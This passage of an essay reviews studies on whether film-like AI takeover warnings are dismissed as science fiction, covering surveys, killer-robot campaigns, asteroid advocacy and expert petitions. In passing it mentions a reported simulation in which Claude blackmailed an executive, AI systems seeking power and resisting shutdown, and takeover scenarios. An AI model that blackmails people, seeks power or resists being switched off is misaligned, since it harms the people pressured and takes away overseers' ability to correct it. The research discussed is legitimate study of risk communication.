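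The ten also meant different things. One wrote that "these people watch a little too many sci fi movies", which is the borrowing claim. Another did not think AI would take over as it does in films, which is a claim about probability. A third said that a popular topic in fiction isn't necessarily likely to become reality.

The survey probably undercounted the reaction, because the researchers coded only what people explicitly wrote. One respondent dismissed "catastrophic fairy tales without scientific basis" and another called the risk of extinction "really far-fetched". The report gives both comments as examples of the belief that humans will control AI. Many of those who said that AI would not cause extinction didn't explain why, and some may have been thinking of a film.

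Open questions also pick up only the reasons people think of and bother to type. When planning a survey in 2024, Rethink Priorities noted that open questions tend to bring out whatever is "top of mind". It cited a study in which about 7% of American respondents mentioned AI when they had to name threats themselves. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey, 59% of Americans agreed with the extinction statement when they saw it written down. The two questions are too different for an exact comparison, but people clearly endorse many things they wouldn't volunteer.

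If Rethink Priorities had listed "It sounds like science fiction" as an option, many more than ten people might have chosen it. But that count would have been too high, because some of them would have chosen a reason that hadn't occurred to them until they read it.

To estimate roughly how large the undercount might be, suppose that all 80 people who said AI would not cause extinction were really reacting to the idea's resemblance to a film. Together with the ten who mentioned science fiction, they would make up at most 8% of the sample. There is no evidence that the figure is anywhere near that high, though some people who gave other reasons could also have had films in mind.

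Rethink Priorities points out that people may not know why they disagree. They may have come up with their stated reasons afterwards, which could distort the count in either direction. A respondent may find the idea silly but write something more respectable about climate change, or may reject it for another reason but make a joke about films.

A bigger limitation is that the respondents were reacting to a single sentence with no plot, characters or date, so they had very little to compare with a film. The sentence also mentioned pandemics and nuclear war, which made it easy to reply that those were more important. Readers of *AI 2027* might well bring up science fiction far more often than 1% of the time, but the survey didn't test this.

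It does suggest that temporal distancing, or something close to it, was much more common than the science-fiction objection. About 74 people said that AI wasn't a threat yet, while ten mentioned science fiction. One thought that any such risk was "years, decades, if not a century off". Another remembered writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and noted that we were still here 39 years later. But not everyone in this group accepted that AI would ever be dangerous, and some said only that current systems were too weak.

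Rethink Priorities was struck by how many respondents reasoned that because AI could not cause extinction now, nobody needed to worry about it now. That follows only if AI improves slowly or people can respond quickly once it becomes dangerous, and respondents rarely said either. Some of their evidence is also outdated. One person felt that we couldn't be close to the danger because Siri still had trouble taking dictation.

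## Experiments on alarming messages about AI

The fiction-label experiments used stories about subjects such as murder, refugees and religious faith. Researchers have also tested warnings about AI and about weapons that choose their own targets. Several of these studies only compare people who received an alarming message with people who didn't, or the same people before and after receiving one. They can show whether alarming messages persuade people, but not whether a resemblance to films makes those messages less persuasive.

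### Reminding people of killer robots

Campaigners for a treaty against autonomous weapons, which attack targets without a human decision, call the weapons "killer robots". Supporters of the weapons accuse the campaigners of using films to frighten the public. A commenter on the political science blog Duck of Minerva worried instead that such "comic-book like language" would make a serious issue easier to belittle.

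The comment appeared under a post by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, who had tested the phrase on 1,000 Americans through the polling company YouGov. She asked half of them about autonomous weapons in dry military language and the other half about "lethal robots". In a second question, she referred to either a campaign to ban fully autonomous weapons or the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots". The answers barely differed, and under either wording most people opposed the weapons and supported the idea of a ban campaign.

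Carpenter replied to the commenter that she had wanted to test both possibilities and found little effect in either direction, "at least on this test". With 500 people in each group, the margin of error for the difference between them is about 6 percentage points, so the phrase could have moved opinion by a few points without her detecting it.

Kevin Young and Carpenter (2018) also tested whether reminding people of films changes their opinion of autonomous weapons. As they explain in an article for Good Authority, a political science website, they asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which films and television shows they had seen from a list of popular titles, several of them about killer robots. Half answered before giving their opinion of autonomous weapons, and half answered afterwards. The early reminder made no significant difference to people's opinions overall, and neither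 did the phrase "killer robots". The study followed up Carpenter's earlier analysis and may have used some of the same respondents, so the two results may not be independent.

The exception was people who had seen a lot of science fiction. They opposed the weapons more than other respondents did, and even more if they had answered the film questions first. Young and Carpenter call the effect among fans strong, but they don't quantify it in their article.

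The researchers couldn't randomise how many films people had watched, so fans may oppose the weapons for some other reason, perhaps because they follow news about technology. That explains the effect of the reminder less well, because the researchers controlled the order of the questions. But the heaviest viewers were a small part of the sample, and differences within a small group are more likely to be due to chance.

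The experiment tests whether thinking about fiction changes what people want done. It doesn't test whether fiction changes how likely they think a particular disaster is, since participants weren't asked. If a reminder of films generally led people to dismiss a danger, those who received it should have been less opposed to the weapons. They weren't, and among fans the reminder seems to have increased opposition.

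However, autonomous weapons are an easier case than an AI takeover, because a person can object to a machine deciding whom to kill without accepting any forecast about what machines will do. Someone who opposes the weapons after thinking about *The Terminator* might still dismiss a story in which an AI defeats an army as implausible.

Information about the weapons did affect people's opinions of them. Duck of Minerva's *how not to measure the public conscience* (2016) describes a study by Michael Horowitz, who asked a version of Carpenter's question but told some respondents to assume that the weapons would protect American troops and work better than the alternatives. He found that opposition depended on this context. Carpenter, who wrote the post, disputed his conclusions about public opinion. But it makes sense that people would care more about what a weapon does than about its name.

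### Catastrophic headlines

The largest experiments on extinction warnings were designed to test whether such warnings distract people from harms that AI is already causing, such as biased decisions. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three studies with a total of 10,800 people from the online panel Prolific. The first study had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

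Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening texts to read like the *New York Times*.

The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's answers. The researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests a few will look significant by chance. The adjusted *p*-values allow for this, and the usual threshold for significance is 0.05.

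| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
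| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. That concern fell by 0.42 in the second study, which is the best evidence of distraction, but the effect disappeared in the larger third study.

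*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of describing AI as if it were human, points out that these experiments are evidence only that extinction warnings don't distract individual readers from present harms. The warnings could still draw funding, expertise or regulators' attention away from those harms, even if no reader cared less about them.

In these studies, headlines warning of extinction had a small effect, in the direction that people who issue such warnings would want. If nearly everyone who read one had dismissed it as science fiction, the headlines should have had no effect.

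But it isn't clear what people came to believe. For the capability question, participants rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each harm. Someone might give a higher rating because they now thought AI could cause a catastrophe, while still doubting that it would. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this problem after the first study and added separate questions about how likely each outcome was in the next ten years and how much it would matter. But the effect they call consistent is the one on capability. Temporal distancing could produce this pattern of answers.

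The headlines may also have made AI seem more powerful in general. In the first study, they raised AI's perceived capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points, nearly two-thirds of the increase for existential harm.

In the third study, people rated existential harms as less likely than immediate ones but about equal in impact. It is strange to rate the end of humanity as no worse than biased software. Perhaps the ten-point scale left too little room at the top, or people struggled to take the "if it were to occur" part of the question seriously. *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, a University of Zurich press release about the research, interprets the public's views more favourably, saying that people can tell theoretical dangers from tangible problems and take both seriously.

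These experiments test whether people believe a catastrophic message, but not whether they would believe it more if it were less like a film, because the existential headlines all looked like serious journalism and the control group had nothing to read. Hoes and Gilardi also measured whether people would support and sign a petition for responsible AI development, which is closer to action than belief is, but their article focuses on the ratings of capability, likelihood and impact.

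### Longer warnings

A few headlines give readers little reason to change their minds. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave some participants much more to read. Their "Doomsday" packet contained excerpts from a paper on catastrophic AI risks, a *New York Times* article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and an Anthropic report on simulations in which Claude blackmailed an executive. The researchers analysed answers from 97 Americans with no background in computer science who read the packet and got at least seven of nine comprehension questions right.

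Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors to compare each person's answers before and after reading. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the results are if there was a change than if there was none. People became more negative about whether AI is good or bad for society, with a Bayes factor of 147,324 in favour of a change. They also lost confidence that testing can make AI safe, with a Bayes factor of about 37. These figures measure the strength of the evidence for a change, so even the first one doesn't mean that opinions moved far.

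The result about safety testing is less trustworthy than the one about society. The researchers asked the same question about society before and after the reading, but they asked different questions about safety testing, and everyone received them in the same order. If the later questions were harder to answer optimistically, confidence would have appeared to fall whatever people had read.

The questions about losing control of AI, such as whether humans might no longer be able to turn off sufficiently advanced systems, are the most relevant to takeover scenarios. The packet discussed AI systems seeking power, but the evidence that it changed answers to these questions was inconclusive. Readers may have become gloomier about AI without becoming more likely to expect a takeover. The study may instead have missed an effect, because the sample was small and these questions changed between the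 two surveys.

The evidence favoured little or no change in whether people held users or developers responsible for harm, or in their overall view of whether AI will replace human workers. So the packet didn't make people agree with every worrying statement about AI.

The main experiment tested the effect of anthropomorphic language, which attributes human qualities to AI, on the other 718 participants. They read neutral articles about either chatbots or the systems that recommend films and products. In one passage, some participants read that nobody fully understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". When the researchers combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no meaningful effect of the wording on 12 of 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other.

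Hou and colleagues found little sign that human-sounding language alone makes a warning about AI seem silly or more frightening in a single reading. The finding is relevant to takeover scenarios, which treat an AI as a character with thoughts and plans. But the articles they tested had no plot, and using a few human-sounding verbs is very different from portraying an AI as a villain.

They also asked people to describe a conversation between a person and a chatbot. People used more anthropomorphic language after reading the Doomsday packet. The paper calls this strong evidence, but its Bayes factor of 2.671 is weak by the usual standards.

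*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) also found that people came to agree more with the warning. It surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Soares summarised the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end.

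About 180 people came, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, with 29 people raising their estimate, 6 lowering it and 54 keeping it the same. The median rose further, from 50% to 70%, but people chose from ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so it could only move from the midpoint of one range to the midpoint of another.

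Those who knew least about the subject changed most:

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One person had heard nothing about the subject before.) The fall among experts came from just two people.

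The study had no control group, so Kestin and Soares can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of sitting in a room where a speaker has just made them. People may have felt some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study, which is another reason for someone else to repeat it.

Another 40 people completed only the first survey, possibly because they were unimpressed. If none of them changed their estimates, the average increase among everyone who took the first survey would be about 4.4 points instead of 6.4, and it would be lower still if some became more sceptical.

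A bigger problem is that the audience was already worried about AI. Before the talk, the typical person in the matched sample put the risk at about 50%, and 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question about extinction was 5%. People who would dismiss the subject as science fiction probably didn't attend. The event is therefore some evidence that arguments can raise belief in the risk among people willing to listen to them, but it provides almost no evidence about people who aren't.

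Agreement that AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement from 73% to 85%. These answers come closer to measuring the last step, from belief to action, but people can agree with a statement without acting on it.

### Which warnings would make people act?

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages by asking which would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. They surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 about 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last overall.

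The researchers used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages, chosen at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling. Each message appeared about 3,500 times across the survey.

In the simplest way of scoring such a test, a message's score is:

(times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) / times shown

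If a message appeared 3,500 times, and 700 people chose it as the most compelling and 1,050 as the least, it would score −0.1. Forcing people to choose has an advantage over asking them to rate each message, because many people would give nearly everything a high rating.

But the scores are only relative. Every question produces one "most" and one "least", so the scores must balance out around zero. Some theme has to come last, even if all six are very persuasive or none is persuasive at all. We can conclude that people found the existential messages less compelling than those about jobs, but not that the existential messages failed to move them.

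Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about extinction. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made a person doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the overall result for its theme. The researchers think the theme of a message matters more than how it is written, and existential risk did poorly in nearly every demographic group. It ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

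The authors work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and Blue State, and they write as advocates who want to mobilise the public behind AI regulation. They have a reason to want the right answer, since a campaign built on weak messages would fail. But they argue in the first part of the paper that extinction warnings don't mobilise people, and their test result then matches that view. Other researchers should repeat the test with existential messages written by people who expect such messages to work.

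Their explanation resembles the science-fiction objection. They write that people underestimate exponential growth, so the scenario in *AI 2027* "'feels' unrealistic" and is easy to dismiss. They also suggest that films lead audiences to associate an AI takeover with superhero villains. They add that people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to engage with dangers they have never experienced.

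Any of these could be true, but the message test measured none of them. Participants weren't asked whether a message felt fictional, how likely its claim was, or whether it made them think about death. The paper acknowledges that it has no direct experimental evidence that mechanisms such as avoiding thoughts of death operate in this case. People could have ranked the existential messages last because they disbelieved them, or because they believed them but felt that a petition would do little to prevent extinction.

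Other figures in the paper suggest that disbelief isn't the whole explanation. It cites polls in which around 60% of people are concerned about losing control of AI. In its own survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs. The questions weren't identical, but if the two worries are about equally common, the number of worried people can't explain why the jobs theme came first and the loss-of-control theme last. People who worry about both may want politicians to deal with jobs first.

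Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk, although such weapons could also kill enormous numbers of people. So the size of a disaster doesn't by itself make a message weak. Familiarity may explain the difference, since most people have seen pictures of Hiroshima. Trippenbach and colleagues make a similar argument about *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, which they credit with mobilising the public. The film was fictional, but many viewers had lived through the Second World War and knew what a destroyed city looked like.

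### Varying how fictional the same scenario feels

None of the studies described here randomly varied how fictional the same AI scenario felt. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, came closest, in a survey of 111 AI experts, most of them academic researchers. Field randomly assigned each expert one of four readings: an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, chosen as a vivid, emotional near-future scenario; a sober explanation of the dangers by the computer scientist Stuart Russell; Bill Joy's warning about several technologies; or a *WIRED* article that didn't mention extinction.

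The experts rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", before and after the readings. Their concern rose slightly, but neither the rise nor the differences between the readings were statistically significant. The experts found Russell's text the most convincing. One expert, when asked what was wrong with the reading, complained that there was "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

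That complaint is close to the science-fiction objection, but it is one person's comment. The experiment was also too small to show much, since only 87 experts continued past the readings, or about 22 for each text if the groups were equal. With groups that small, the true difference between two readings would have to be about 0.85 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of being detected. A vivid scenario could have been considerably more or less persuasive to experts than Russell's explanation without Field being able to tell.

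Even with thousands of experts, a difference between the results for the Aschenbrenner and Russell texts would have been hard to interpret, because the texts differ in both author and argument.

An experiment comparing two versions of one scenario, one more like a film than the other, would need a fairly large sample because the effect might be small. To detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations four times out of five, it would need about 1,570 people in each group, or 3,140 in all. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 4,800 for their third study.

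## The reputational cost of taking a film-like risk seriously

People answer survey experiments anonymously, so the experiments can't measure how giving the same answers under their own names would affect their reputations. An official might think there is a 5% chance that AI systems will take control from humans, and might quietly arrange for someone to study the risk. The same official might refuse to be quoted about it, for fear of seeming to have been swayed by *The Terminator*.

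Science-fiction stigma is the loss of standing that people expect or suffer for taking seriously a risk known from films. It can be distinguished from disbelief by comparing what a person says in public with what they say in confidence. Someone who thinks the risk is nonsense will say so in both places. A gap between the two answers suggests that the person is worried about the consequences of speaking openly, but those may have nothing to do with films, such as a fall in a share price or the loss of a job.

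### How a worried group can stay silent

A group can stay silent even when most of its members are worried. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most people privately hold a view but think most others don't.

Suppose seven members of a ten-person committee think that AI takeover deserves a study. Each of the seven would propose one if they expected at most four colleagues to sneer. Only three would sneer, but each of the seven expects eight to, so nobody proposes it. Their silence can then look like further evidence that sensible people don't take the subject seriously.

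They shouldn't learn much from that. Suppose a member starts out thinking that a particular colleague is 60% likely to be worried, and that worried people mention it at only one meeting in twenty. After a meeting in which the colleague says nothing, the probability should fall only to about 59%:

(0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4) ≈ 0.588

People's silence about a film-like risk doesn't show that they are unconcerned, because voicing concern can hurt their reputations. Jokes make their views even harder to judge, because people who find the idea silly can say so without hurting theirs, and worried people may laugh along.

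Pluralistic ignorance doesn't always explain why people keep quiet about their fear. If the AI executives Coxon described admit their fear to one another, they know they aren't alone, so they must be worried about what other people, such as investors or politicians, will think.

### The asteroid "giggle factor"

Astronomers who warned about asteroids had this problem for years. The Dish's *From Amnesia To Armageddon* (2013) quotes Don Yeomans, who ran NASA's programme on near-Earth objects, recalling "the giggle factor" of the early 1990s. People would laugh and ask when an asteroid had last hit. Yeomans thought they took the threat less seriously because nobody saw the objects, which is closer to the absurdity heuristic than to an objection based on films.

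In *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (1998), the astronomer Clark Chapman, who was involved from early on, puts the chance of an object more than a kilometre wide hitting Earth at about one in a thousand per century. He recalls that engineering students at MIT worked out in the late 1960s what to do about an asteroid on a collision course, and that their study "led nowhere". He also writes that a senior NASA official deliberately played the subject down, but doesn't say why. The official may have found the subject embarrassing, or may have thought that other science deserved the money.

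In July 1994, fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter and left dark scars that lasted for months. When Gizmodo Australia (2019) interviewed asteroid scientists, most mentioned how important the comet had been to their work.

The next burst of attention came in 1998. In March, astronomers announced that a mile-wide asteroid had a small chance of hitting Earth in 2028, and withdrew the warning a day later. The film *Deep Impact* opened in May and *Armageddon* in July. A House subcommittee held a hearing on asteroids on 21 May, and that summer NASA set up its Near-Earth Object Observations Program, according to SpaceDaily's *Twenty Years of Planetary Defense*.

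The two films probably do not deserve all the credit for the asteroid search, because asteroid fiction had already been around for about twenty years without producing much of one. Chapman mentions *Meteor*, a "grade C movie" from 1979, and several novels from the same decade, including one by Arthur C. Clarke. The pseudonymous writer skluug, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who thought that the two films were the first about asteroids. Ord said that the comet got people thinking and that the films then made a splash that coincided with political support.

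Much of the political work also came before the 1998 films. NASA completed a study of the hazard for Congress in 1992. In 1995 it promised Congress to identify all the dangerous objects within ten years, as the Los Angeles Times' *Sometimes the Sky Does Fall* reported in November 2000. At the May 1998 hearing, when one of the films had been out for less than two weeks, the chairman opened by praising Congressman Brown's "long track record" of pushing the government to catalogue asteroids, according to *Asteroids* (1998), a summary of the session.

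The laughter continued after the films. Time wrote that "legions of nonbelievers" remained. More than two years later, the Los Angeles Times found American astronomers still complaining about the giggle factor, with NASA years behind schedule and spending only $2 million a year. In *Planetary Defense*, France (2000), an Air Force officer, wrote that the subject raised eyebrows at both cocktail parties and budget hearings. He noticed that even its most ardent supporters shared a chuckle about it, which nobody would do when discussing an epidemic or genocide.

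There is little sign that the films did harm. Politicians could use them to make light of the risk or to argue for funding. In a later debate about searching for smaller objects, TerraDaily quotes Representative Anthony Weiner joking that the worst asteroid risk had seemed to be a sequel to one of the two films. He then argued that if Hollywood could spend $100 million on a summer film, the country could afford to give NASA what it needed. NASA's head of space science thought it was too early to extend the search.

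The people closest to the events treated the films as a secondary influence. Chapman wrote in October 1998 that they were "beginning to force more serious consideration" of the hazard. Morrison, Harris and colleagues (2003), in *Dealing with the Impact Hazard*, credited the advocacy of asteroid researchers, helped by "timely publicity" from the comet and the two films. They were asteroid researchers themselves, so they had a reason to credit advocacy, but the dates support their account. The films probably helped a little, though less than the comet.

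By 2002 the search had found more than half of the thousand or so near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre. So officials can fund work on a risk while people are still giggling about it, at least when the work is cheap. But asteroids were an easier case than AI, because astronomers can calculate an orbit decades ahead and the comet had shown what an impact looks like. Ord wasn't optimistic about repeating the success with other catastrophic risks.

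### Campaigning against killer robots

The movement against autonomous weapons provides the clearest evidence that a resemblance to films delayed action. Charli Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners and observed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots at key events for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016). She had already described the campaign's dealings with science fiction in Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014).

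The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists and philosophers, asked established disarmament organisations for help. The organisations refused because they worried that people would see the issue as "science fiction" or accuse them of stirring up Hollywood-style fears. They launched a campaign only in 2013, by Carpenter's count six years after scientists began raising the alarm. Campaigners may have given her a simpler reason than the real one, since organisations also refuse causes for lack of money or staff. Still, this is stigma as defined above, because the organisations declined over how the subject would make them look and did not claim that the weapons were impossible.

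Opponents did use science fiction to attack campaigners against autonomous weapons, as the campaigners had feared. At a United Nations meeting in Geneva in May 2014, no campaigner mentioned *RoboCop* or *The Terminator* in arguments on the floor. Only defenders of the weapons brought up science fiction, and they did so to dismiss the campaign as hype. One expert opened his slides with a picture from *Terminator 2* and promised to be "objective" instead of demonising the weapons.

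In Carpenter's survey experiment, the phrase "killer robots" hardly changed anyone's opinion. The organisations seem to have predicted their professional critics' reactions well, but they may have overestimated how many ordinary people would laugh.

After the launch, the campaigners used the film-like name but avoided most of the film-like content. Marc Garlasco, a veteran of such campaigns, compared this to a character in *Game of Thrones* who wears an insult as armour. He thought everyone would be aware of the science-fiction association even if nobody mentioned it, so it was better to acknowledge it and move on to the real world. The campaigners used "killer robots" in press releases because people would understand the term. In reports for governments, they used "fully autonomous weapons" and discussed the laws of war. The campaign's mascot was a friendly robot called David Wreckham. But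 the campaigners couldn't control newspaper editors, who put pictures of Terminators above articles, to the dismay of the writers.

Good Authority published Carpenter's article as a defence of the campaign, and she plainly sympathises with it. There was also only one campaign, so we can't tell from her article whether a drier name would have worked better.

### What researchers will read and study

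Scientists also have reputations to protect. In December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling* (Gates and Burns) reported a pilot study of 28 machine-learning researchers, picked at random from people with papers at three leading conferences in 2021. The researchers rated a set of introductions to AI risk on how much they liked them, how much they agreed with them and how informative they were.

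The machine-learning researchers preferred technical pieces written by others in their field, and rated a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt highest. They tended not to like essays by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, which were popular among people already worried about AI. Some commented that they disliked the focus on existential risk, and some wanted writing that was "realistic" and not "speculative".

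It is hard to say whether that was stigma, because a scientist may dislike speculation either because being associated with it is embarrassing or because it is often wrong. Readers of the study also pointed out that Steinhardt's posts barely mentioned existential risk, so the researchers may have liked them because there was little to disagree with. Nobody asked the researchers whether a text had changed their minds.

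One commenter suggested repeating the study with the authors' names swapped, because they suspected that people find a claim "deep" when it comes from someone they respect and "speculative" when it comes from a stranger. That would be a good test of stigma, because the arguments would stay the same while the reputational risk of agreeing with them changed. One of the study's authors replied that they probably wouldn't have the time, money or access to researchers to run it. The existing study is small and dated. It covered 28 people, most of whom had probably never used a chatbot that could write a decent paragraph.

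Researchers may also avoid a film-like subject because it is hard to study. In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) ask why behavioural scientists so rarely run experiments on technologies that don't exist yet. They have run such experiments themselves on self-driving cars, asking people whom a car should save in an unavoidable crash.

Their explanation is that such experiments may not be valid. Participants may be bad at guessing how they would behave in an unfamiliar future, and some will fill in the gaps from science fiction. The researchers may also picture the technology wrongly. About twenty years ago, for example, surveys asked people how they felt about using nanotechnology to enhance their minds, but nanotechnology didn't develop that way. Society may also change in the meantime, as when the COVID pandemic made people more willing to accept care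 robots.

Rahwan and colleagues think these problems may have created a cycle. Scientists stay away because there are no accepted methods, so nobody develops any. From the outside this looks just like pluralistic ignorance, but it needs a different remedy, because reassuring scientists that nobody will laugh at them doesn't make their experiments valid.

The paper recommends choosing technologies that have at least a small-scale prototype and moderate effects that appear quickly. An AI takeover fits these criteria very poorly, and the paper advises breaking AI into narrower applications. A scientist could therefore refuse to run an experiment on a takeover scenario without finding it embarrassing or impossible. But the paper offers the cycle as a plausible explanation and doesn't test it against ridicule as an alternative, and both could contribute.

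### Signing together

Suppose 100 researchers are worried about AI, and each would say so publicly if at least 20 others already had. They all stay silent because none of them will go first. An organiser can solve this by collecting signatures privately and publishing them all at once, so that no signatory has to speak out alone.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected scientists in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In a short introduction, the Center wrote that it can be difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to create common knowledge, which means that people know how many experts are worried and also know that everyone else knows. Without common knowledge,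 people who share a worry may all stay silent about it.

The statement was also hard to ridicule, because its comparison with pandemics and nuclear war sounded sober and no one who signed it had to defend a plot in which machines seize a power grid. This probably attracted more signatories, but it also meant that the statement did much less for anyone who wanted to publish a takeover scenario. That could still be as embarrassing as before, even though it had become more respectable to say that the risk of extinction matters.

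In July 2026, employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". An employee who signs such a letter may worry more about seeming disloyal than about seeming childish, and signing with colleagues eases both worries. A manager can't as easily treat a concern as one person's eccentricity when people across the industry share it.

It would be easy to read the two documents as proof that the stigma has faded. But a longer list of names can have other causes, as these invented figures show:

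| Situation | Researchers | Worried | Share of the worried who sign | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| Stigma falls | 1,000 | 200 | 30% | 60 |
| More people become worried | 1,000 | 600 | 10% | 60 |
| The field grows | 3,000 | 600 | 10% | 60 |

Signatures triple in each of the last three rows, but speaking has become easier in only one of them. To tell which row matches the real situation, we would need an anonymous survey of how many people are worried but don't sign. It would also help to find people who agreed with the 2023 statement, declined to sign it for fear of how it would look, and have since signed something similar. Asking researchers to guess their colleagues' views would show whether they still overestimate their colleagues' scorn.

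Hinton had already left Google when he signed, and Coxon resigned before he posted his warning, so their cases tell us little about what happens to people who speak out and stay in their jobs. Hubinger is better evidence because he publicly gave a numerical estimate of the danger while working at Anthropic. But Anthropic talks about catastrophic risk more than most employers do, and he might have had a harder time in a government department. The insults have also continued. Guerrero-Saade called this way of thinking childish that same month.

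### Whether some ridicule is useful

Some stigma may be worth keeping. Nobody has time to examine every prediction of doom, and people who expect to look foolish if they are wrong have a reason to check first. After the asteroid false alarm of March 1998, for example, Chapman thought that the astronomers shouldn't have alerted the press until they knew what they were doing, and that they had to avoid looking like Chicken Little in case they one day needed to issue a real warning. He followed this advice in his testimony to Congress that May, *The Threat of Impact by Near-Earth Asteroids* (1998), where he said that people could "still sleep well at night".

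A warning is also more informative when the person giving it gives something up to do so, as Coxon did by resigning. If people began to win applause for warning of extinction, we would learn less from their warnings.

Willingness to be ridiculed for taking a film-like risk seriously shows only that a person is sincere, and cranks are sincere too. Ridicule also does the most harm to people with the most standing to lose, so a senior official or a careful scientist may stay silent when someone with no reputation would feel free to speak. This could easily make the public debate worse, because it removes some of the best-informed people and leaves critics to complain about the ones who remain.

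People laugh at claims because of how they sound, so asteroid impacts were laughed at just like far worse ideas. Asking astronomers to show their orbit calculations would have given them as strong a reason to be careful as ridicule did, and those who had done the calculations properly could have passed that test.

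## Telling audiences that AI risk is not like The Terminator

People who warn about AI often try to avoid ridicule by telling audiences that the danger is not like *The Terminator*. This is a form of distancing, which means trying to separate a scenario from familiar film images.

In March 2021 the journalist Matt Yglesias played a clip from *Terminator 2* on the podcast The Weeds and asked his guest, fellow journalist Kelsey Piper, whether the threat was "for real". Piper's answer is quoted by skluug, who argues against distancing AI risk from the film. She didn't think the risk looked much like *Terminator*, and she thought that crazy science fiction had damaged work on the subject. She said people would of course find the idea ridiculous if they pictured robots with guns that had developed "a deep loathing for humanity". She offered the cigarette company Philip Morris as a better comparison.

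Yudkowsky and the podcaster Sam Harris had a similar exchange three years earlier, according to a transcript from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI"* (2018). Harris wanted to "close the door" to the "cartoon fear" that AIs will spontaneously become malicious. Yudkowsky said that people on all sides were annoyed with journalists for putting a picture of the Terminator on every article.

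In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute recalls that every early article about the institute's work on AI risk "had a Terminator in it". The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on AI and other dangers. Javorsky is speaking from memory, but Horváthová (2025), in *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, also observes that news stories about AI often refer to well-known fiction.

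### Ways of avoiding the film

Piper, Harris and Javorsky all deny that AI is malicious. Javorsky says that AI systems "have no malevolence, no human intent to them whatsoever". This corrects the belief that an AI would have to hate people to harm them. But it could also reassure someone who stops listening there, because something without malice sounds harmless.

Communicators also try to keep robots out of discussions of AI risk, and sometimes out of the pictures that go with them. Yudkowsky, for example, has complained about journalists using pictures of robots. But editors choose the photographs, as the campaigners against killer robots discovered.

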